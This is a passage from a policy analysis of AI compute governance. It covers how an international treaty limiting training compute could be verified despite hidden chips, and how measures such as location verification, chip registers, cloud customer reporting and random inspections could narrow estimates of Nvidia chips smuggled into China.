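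Compute is therefore a better trigger for early notice, and capability tests are a better basis for deciding what developers must do. A regulator could require notice above a low compute threshold, which costs developers little, and impose expensive safeguards only after testing. But a low threshold gives early warning only about runs that developers declare. If a run is undeclared, the regulator may be able to learn about it before the model is finished only from the cloud provider that rented out the chips or an employee who reports the project.

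## Could an international compute agreement be verified with chips unaccounted for?

Countries could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs even if some chips were missing from the records. The strictest proposal would be much harder to verify, because 3,000 hidden H100s could exceed its training limit in about ten days. How many missing chips an agreement can tolerate depends on the limit it sets and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

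### What the proposals require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward such AI, possibly for decades. Its main limits are:

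| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training a model from before the treaty with more than 10²³ additional FLOP | Ban |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100e together or networked | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the compute that the treaty would allow. The limit of 16 H100e is low so that the owner of a cluster too small to require registration couldn't practically break the training ban with it. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to do 10²² FLOP but two years to do 10²⁴.

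Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower problem. Its proposal would check only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and countries could let that work continue under agreed rules, such as compulsory safety tests. Inspectors would have to confirm that declarations are true and that the declared uses follow the rules. They would also have to rule out large undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. A violator will exploit whichever check is weakest, so close monitoring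 of known data centers achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

Scher and Thiergart describe verification methods but don't settle on a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including these three. Four of the eight ban training above a compute threshold that ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the draft treaty, owners would have to declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. Police could interview data center technicians or pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Governments could also buy chips from owners who didn't want to move them to a monitored site. Countries would check each other using inspections, intelligence agencies, electricity data and samples of the sales records.

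Scher and colleagues expect to find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, although the treaty gives countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100e. They argue that most of the world's chips are in a few large facilities, so the count would cover most of the compute early on. The remaining small clusters could still matter, because a hundred undeclared clusters of 99 H100e each would add up to almost 10,000 H100e.

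In Scher and Thiergart's system of declarations and inspections, inspectors would check a random sample of the chips in each declared data center. Cameras and guards at the exits would then stop anyone from removing the chips. Scher and Thiergart think a government that had the chips could probably hide them in sites of 5,000, each site needing only about 6 MW. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Even if splitting a training run among them cost 30% more than using a single data center, a determined government could afford it.

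Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They admit that existing chips "would be a challenge", though inspectors might be able to trace many of them retroactively. They rely more on whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work than on satellite images, which they treat only as a supplement. A large AI project could have many potential informants, since OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centers.

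A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of discovery would be 94% for a team of 287 and 18% for a team of 20. A government would choose loyal people and watch them, which would lower the chance of discovery further. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, so future projects may need fewer people.

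### Why hidden chips may be the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden chips will be the first of these to become impossible as the compute limit falls.

Their argument depends partly on what inspectors can do when they are unsure. They can cut the power to a monitored data center if they can't tell what it is doing, and the coalition can stop production at a factory if they can't track its output. Neither remedy works on chips that nobody knows about. A lower limit also lets a violator use a smaller site, which has fewer employees and is harder to recognize. Inspectors would have more sites to check too. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 MW in 2023, compared with at most about 1,300 above 10 MW.

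However, Koopmanschap and Barten may be too confident about the other two tasks. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. Losing track of 1% of them would add 330,000 H100e to the hidden stock that year. If the owners of 40 million monitored H100e could misuse 1% of their capacity without detection, they would have 400,000 H100e for banned work.

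Monitored chips that were being misused would be harder to combine than chips in a secret data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of about 128 chips, so that each group can serve users but can't exchange data fast enough to train efficiently with the others. But the last resort, cutting power or stopping production, would be very expensive, so countries might accept some uncertainty about monitored chips to avoid it. Hidden chips would then no longer be the only serious gap in verification.

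### Is a million chips really the upper limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster would have no more than about a million chips. They start from the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner at the end of 2025 and expect investigators to trace most of these, but don't calculate how many. Investigators would have to trace 78% to leave a million. If they traced half, 2.25 million would remain, and if they traced 90%, 450,000 would.

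The estimate is also out of date. By the end of September 2026, the world's stock had grown from 20 million to roughly 42 million H100e. If the same share still has no known owner after a careful search, the unaccounted-for amount has grown from 1 million to about 2.1 million H100e.

A more basic problem is that a chip with a known owner can still be hidden. Much of the traced compute belongs to the five large American technology companies, which held about 14.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the US government secretly took 5% of that, 715,000 H100e would be hidden but would still be listed as traced in ownership records. China could do the same with chips that Alibaba or ByteDance bought legally. This problem arises when the two countries try to check each other's enforcement, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge they don't consider.

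A million is a fair guess at the number of chips without a known owner at the end of 2025. These chips belong to many companies and governments, most of which probably have nothing to hide. A single hidden cluster of a million chips is very unlikely, partly because of the power it would need. But a million isn't a safe upper limit on what a government could hide across many sites with its own companies' help.

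### Counting chips like nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to look for missing uranium and plutonium. For chips, the calculation would be:

missing = opening stock + inflow − outflow − closing stock

Suppose a register lists 18 million H100e at the start of a year. During the year, factories add 2.5 million and owners destroy 0.5 million, so there should be 20 million at the end. If inspectors find 19.5 million, 500,000 are missing.

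Some of that difference may come from errors in the records. If the standard error of the balance is 1% of the stock, it is 200,000 H100e. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise an alarm only when the measured shortfall is above

1.645 × 200,000 ≈ 330,000 H100e.

The true shortfall has to be twice as large, about 660,000 H100e, before they have a 95% chance of raising the alarm. Smaller thefts usually go unnoticed:

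| H100e really missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 330,000 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 80% |
| 660,000 | 95% |

By coincidence, 660,000 H100e is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the total compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would raise the chance of an alarm by only eight percentage points, and inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.15% to detect it reliably. Public estimates are far less accurate than the 1% standard error in this example. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's chips understated their total computing power by about 7%. With a standard error of 7%, the smallest shortfall that inspectors could reliably detect would be 4.6 million H100e.

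Large nuclear plants have the same problem because they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% standard error would be 80 kilograms. Inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more, while 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) couldn't meet its own detection goals at such plants.

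Chips are easier to account for than bulk material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Nuclear rules make a similar distinction. Under guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1995), companies with large amounts of the most sensitive nuclear material must monitor both material being processed and discrete items. Inspectors can check discrete items against a list, so the error in the count doesn't have to grow with the size of the stock.

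Random checks can then be very effective. Suppose that inspectors pick serial numbers from the factories' records and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of all chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 100,000 of 20 million chips are missing, about 600 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10,000 are missing, the same chance takes about 6,000 checks, which is still a small number for an international inspectorate.

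Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If owners have lost or scrapped 1% of all chips without keeping records, 600 checks should turn up about six of those, plus three of the 100,000 hidden chips. Finding nine missing chips instead of six could easily be chance. Inspectors could tell the difference with around 5,300 checks, but only if they already knew that the innocent share was 1%. Retired chips hardly affect estimates of world compute, but they could make a hidden stock much harder to detect. The draft treaty's rule on certified destruction would help with chips that break later, but nobody can certify the destruction of chips scrapped in 2024.

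Serial numbers also help only if inspectors can trust both the list and the numbers on the hardware. In the Supermicro case, the smugglers allegedly moved serial-number stickers to dummy servers. American inspectors might doubt Huawei's production records, and outside estimates of its output vary too much to confirm them. For Nvidia chips smuggled into China, the last buyer in the records is often a front company in Southeast Asia. With a complete list, inspectors could tell that these chips were missing, but not that they were in China.

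### How long a hidden stock needs

The time it takes to break a limit is

days = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 3.4 × 10¹⁹).

This uses 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. The columns cover the range of limits in the proposals.

| Hidden H100e | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
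| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would divide every time in the table by 2.5. In practice, a secret project would take longer than the table shows because it would need to run experiments first and might have to coordinate many small sites.

With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer with only 1,000 hidden H100e could break the limit in a month. The resulting model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since many existing models took more compute to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave room for better algorithms. Using as much compute as Grok 4's training is estimated to have taken would require about four years with 10,000 hidden H100e, or about five months with 100,000.

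With 100,000 H100e, a country could also finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between updates of the register, since the run would take 29 days and the updates are 90 days apart. It could even take the chips from a declared site after one update and return them before the next, unless cameras or inspectors were watching the site in between. With 10,000 H100e, the same run would last through at least three updates.

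Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a country would have to be able to hide no more than 1% of the chips it could otherwise use. China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its limit would be 18,000. By the median estimate of compute smuggled into the country, hiding less than 3% of it would exceed that limit. The United States had about 14.4 million H100e, so its limit would be 144,000, which is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days. An absolute limit on hidden chips therefore seems a better goal than a percentage.

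### Hidden chips get old, but algorithms improve

If an agreement tracks all new chips, nobody can add to the hidden stock, and countries have to search for old chips only once. The hidden chips gradually fail and become a smaller share of the world's compute as monitored chips replace and outnumber them.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute needed to match a given model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold a year, or halves about every eight months. The table shows what happens to 10,000 hidden H100e if 10% of them fail each year and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100e. The last two columns give the time the hidden chips would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

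| Years | Hidden H100e still working | Share of world stock | Time if algorithms stop improving | Time if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.02% | 330 days | 110 days |
| 2 | 8,100 | 0.006% | 360 days | 40 days |
| 3 | 7,300 | 0.002% | 400 days | 15 days |
| 5 | 5,900 | 0.0003% | 500 days | 2 days |

After five years, the hidden stock is a tiny fraction of the world's chips, but algorithmic progress lets it train the same model more than 100 times faster than at the start. Two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to cancel out this rate of progress.

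A single invention could also suddenly shorten the time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another reduction of that size would cut the initial 290 days to about 40.

For this reason their treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to about 11% a year, chip failures at 10% a year would offset it, and the hidden stock of chips would stop becoming more dangerous. But research is harder to monitor than chips, because an algorithm takes up almost no space. Scher and colleagues find it encouraging that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions, including some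 meant to detect secret projects.

The shrinking share is reassuring only under some types of agreement. If leading developers can keep training larger models under supervision, a secret project with old chips falls further behind them. This gives governments time to prepare. Baker and colleagues see that as the main long-term purpose of verification, because they doubt that any agreement could hold a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely.

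Under the draft treaty, however, the largest legal training run stays at 10²⁴ FLOP no matter how many monitored chips there are. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 100 times the size of the largest legal one. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not only their share of the total. An agreement that stops everyone else from advancing needs much more reliable detection of hidden chips than one that lets supervised work continue.

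### How much certainty is enough

Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement soon, if they had the political will to allow physical inspections while better technology is being developed. No single method has to find every chip. If sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 88% chance. That risk might deter a government even though each method is unreliable on its own.

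The methods' chances of detection may not be independent, though, because a government that controls its companies' records and watches their employees can weaken several methods at once. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that without a way to find hidden sites, an agreement covers only the compute that countries choose to show. The nuclear experience offers some support for both views, since the IAEA's own inspections were not enough but violations still came to light. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of them from national intelligence agencies.

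False alarms are another reason for doubt. Suppose inspectors calculate a separate balance for the United States and China every year, and each balance has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if both countries are honest. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first with a request for an explanation, then with focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. That would make a false alarm less damaging but give a real violator more time. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 hidden H100e could finish a run of that size during a month of questions.

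Countries could reduce these problems by setting a limit that inspectors can check. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect from abroad. Similarly, countries could start with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 hidden H100e would need 290 days to exceed, and lower it as their records improved. However, a high limit allows training runs that Scher and colleagues consider far too dangerous.

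### The US–China talks

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed only on general aims. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". These statements don't commit either country to limit its compute or allow inspections of its chips.

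The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. A register of chips would need staff who can do this work on both sides.

Export controls could be a more immediate obstacle. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* identifies their relationship to the talks as one issue that the two governments need to address. A complete Chinese register would include smuggled Nvidia chips, whose serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to the suppliers. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out even if it had no secret AI project. The United States could promise not to use the register for prosecutions, but it would then have to accept that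 chips it had tried to keep out of China would stay there.

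## Which measures would narrow the uncertainty?

Governments can learn more about AI chips without a treaty. Inspecting a random sample of exported chips would do most to narrow the estimate of smuggling, and reports from cloud providers about their customers would do most to narrow the estimate of rented compute. The US Congress has focused on tracking chips' locations, which would mainly cover chips not yet sold.

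### Measuring distance by response time

Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains, an attacker can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so tampering only enlarges the area where the chip might be. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but a busy network in Malaysia could also cause the delay.

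The test fails if another device responds in the chip's place. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a detailed assessment in September 2026. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them, Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

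Still, the three researchers think the debate has paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses, although they expect timed replies to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can cause an error that large. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor.

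Earlier estimates suggested the system would be very cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1 million for several years, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. CSET's proposal costs more, probably partly because it includes physical inspections to follow up on leads.

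Knowing a chip's location also does little to identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms and report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill is not yet law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills' supporters needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell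 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

How much the act would reveal depends on how the Commerce Department applies it. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal describes the choice as one between location tracking and inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory software is not secure enough, so exporters could comply with the law and still provide records that a smuggler could falsify. CSET recommends letting companies choose their method at first, but only from methods that meet its four criteria.

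The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips, but it gave no start date. The software currently monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That would leave out the 4 million Hoppers. The Heritage Foundation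 mentions a demonstration of timed replies on H100s, so older chips could probably take part if their owners installed the software, which smugglers have no reason to do.

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Registers of owners and better customs codes

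A register of chip serial numbers would reduce the uncertainty about who owns the chips. Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. They think BIS could do this without a new law. CSET similarly recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

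Most owners would file honest notices, though smugglers wouldn't. If the register identified the owners of 90% of the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch AI couldn't assign at the end of 2025, investigators would have 336,000 left to explain. Resale records would also help with small purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a Chinese state institute that bought four A100s from a supplier Nvidia hadn't authorized. With a register, investigators could look up the chips' last declared owner and ask who bought them.

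A separate customs code for AI servers would distinguish them from ordinary servers in trade statistics. Countries share the first six digits of each code but can add more digits of their own, so Taiwan and Malaysia could each create one without waiting for a worldwide revision. Analysts could then tell how much of the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese records came from ordinary servers. But a new code wouldn't expose servers that smugglers declare as "computer components", and it couldn't reclassify past shipments.

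### Identity checks by cloud providers

Identifying who uses rented chips requires information about customers. BIS's November licensing rule should produce some of that information. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that data centers already above the rule's limit of about 760 H100e for Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to comply. Faisal also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia won't allocate chips to neoclouds until they list their customers and the capacity each one needs. Nvidia declined to comment.

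The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. It is one of the three bills that Scott agreed to attach to the defense bill. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia has also asked Congress to write the remote-access rule into law.

Regulators need more than a customer's name, and usage reports would also give them the number of chips and hours, from which they could estimate the size of a training run. A customer that rents 2,900 H100s for 100 days has enough compute to reach the EU's threshold. Front companies can still hide a customer's identity, and 20 contracts for 700 H100e each would provide 14,000 H100e while keeping every data center below the licensing limit.

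### More investigators and rewards for informants

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist recommended raising BIS's annual budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested. They estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the bureau's annual spending on enforcing export controls.

Grunewald and Fist also recommended paying whistleblowers through a program modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Some of the known smuggling cases could have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant might receive $20 million to $60 million. In April 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan bill to pay whistleblowers. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

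More investigators and informants would expose more smuggling, including past shipments, but analysts would still have to guess how much remained hidden. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes trackers that American authorities have hidden in selected server shipments, but these have the same limitation. Officials track shipments they already suspect, so analysts can't use the share of those that reaches China to estimate the share among all shipments.

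### What random inspections would do

Random inspections could measure the detection rate, the least certain input in the smuggling estimate. Inspectors would pick exported chips at random, trace the missing ones, and check how many of those found in China already appeared in a known case. If 45% did, the detection rate would be about 45%. To narrow that rate to between 40% and 50% with 90% confidence, inspectors would need to find

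0.45 × 0.55 × (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 270 diverted chips,

each from a different shipment, because chips in the same shipment usually end up in the same place. If a tenth of the sampled chips had gone to China, this would take about 2,700 checks.

The table shows the effect on Epoch AI's diversion estimate. In the last two rows, the share that reached China ranges from half to all of the servers in the Supermicro case, and from none to all of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case.

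| Detection rate | Middle estimate, H100e | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's present range | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 8.9 |
| 40% to 50% | 340,000 | 230,000–460,000 | 2 |
| 10% to 12.5% | 1.4 million | 900,000–1.8 million | 2 |

Inspections would make the estimate much more precise whether they found a high detection rate or a low one. If the rate were 40% to 50%, the resale estimate's median of 700,000 would be well above the new interval, which might mean that analysts had counted chips twice when dealers sold to each other. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

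CSET's simulations favor timed replies because they compare methods by how many diverted chips each detects per dollar. Estimating the total number of diverted chips is a different task. For chips already sold, it requires a random sample that includes owners who would never install tracking software. A government may refuse to let inspectors in, and a missing chip may be broken or lost rather than in China.

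### Ranking the measures

One way to rank new information is by how much it would narrow the estimate of all the compute China could use at the end of 2025. If the errors in the parts of that estimate are independent, the width of the total's interval is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared widths of the parts' intervals. For smuggled chips, the table uses Epoch AI's blended interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which the inspections would replace with 230,000 to 460,000. The other ranges are ChinaTalk's.

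| New information | Width of the 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 million |
| Exact output of Chinese chip designers | 1.79 million |
| Cloud reports that halve the range for rented chips | 1.55 million |
| Inspections that fix the detection rate at 40% to 50% | 1.35 million |
| Both the inspections and the cloud reports | 0.86 million |

Chinese production is the main case where it is unclear how many chips exist, and American rules can do little to reveal the number. But knowing it would barely narrow the range of estimates for total untracked compute.

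The order below the top two in the next table is a judgment, because nobody has measured what those measures would reveal.

| Measure | Unknown it reduces | Does it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Location | Yes |
| Cloud customer and usage reports | User | Yes |
| Timed replies | Location | Only if owners install the software |
| Register of sales and resales | Owner | Only when they change hands |
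| Rewards for whistleblowers | Any of the four | Yes |
| More enforcement staff | Owner and location | Yes |
| Customs codes for AI servers | Location, by country | No |

Timed replies and the register would become more useful each year as they covered a larger share of compute. If every chip sold from January 2027 were on both systems and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, older chips would still make up about 39% of all compute sold by the end of 2027, but only 16% a year later. The two also work better together, because the register shows where a chip should be and timed replies help check whether it is there.

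### Objections

Cloud companies may not want to reveal their customers or the size of their data centers, especially to a supplier like Nvidia that also deals with their competitors. For location data, CSET proposes that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers. The same arrangement could keep customer lists away from Nvidia.

Others worry about government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify officials only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects privacy but makes the data much less useful for estimates, because officials would learn about suspicious chips but not how many chips had passed the check. Companies could fix this by also publishing totals for each country.

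Tracking software could introduce security flaws, and foreign buyers may suspect that it would let the US government spy on them or switch off their chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies doesn't require a backdoor. It does require extra code on the chip, which could have bugs. Independent testing would reduce that risk, but it might not persuade buyers who distrust the US government.

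Nvidia also fears that this distrust could cost it sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were already taking up honest customers' time. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get their chips approved. Faster licenses for buyers who accept verification could therefore win back some of the lost sales.

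Buyers could avoid tracking by turning to suppliers that don't track their chips. Few can do so now, because Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia. If Huawei or another supplier outside American control grew much larger, strict tracking could drive more buyers to it, leaving more of the world's chips off an American register. This would weaken random inspections and cloud reports less, if the countries hosting the data centers applied them to every brand of chip.
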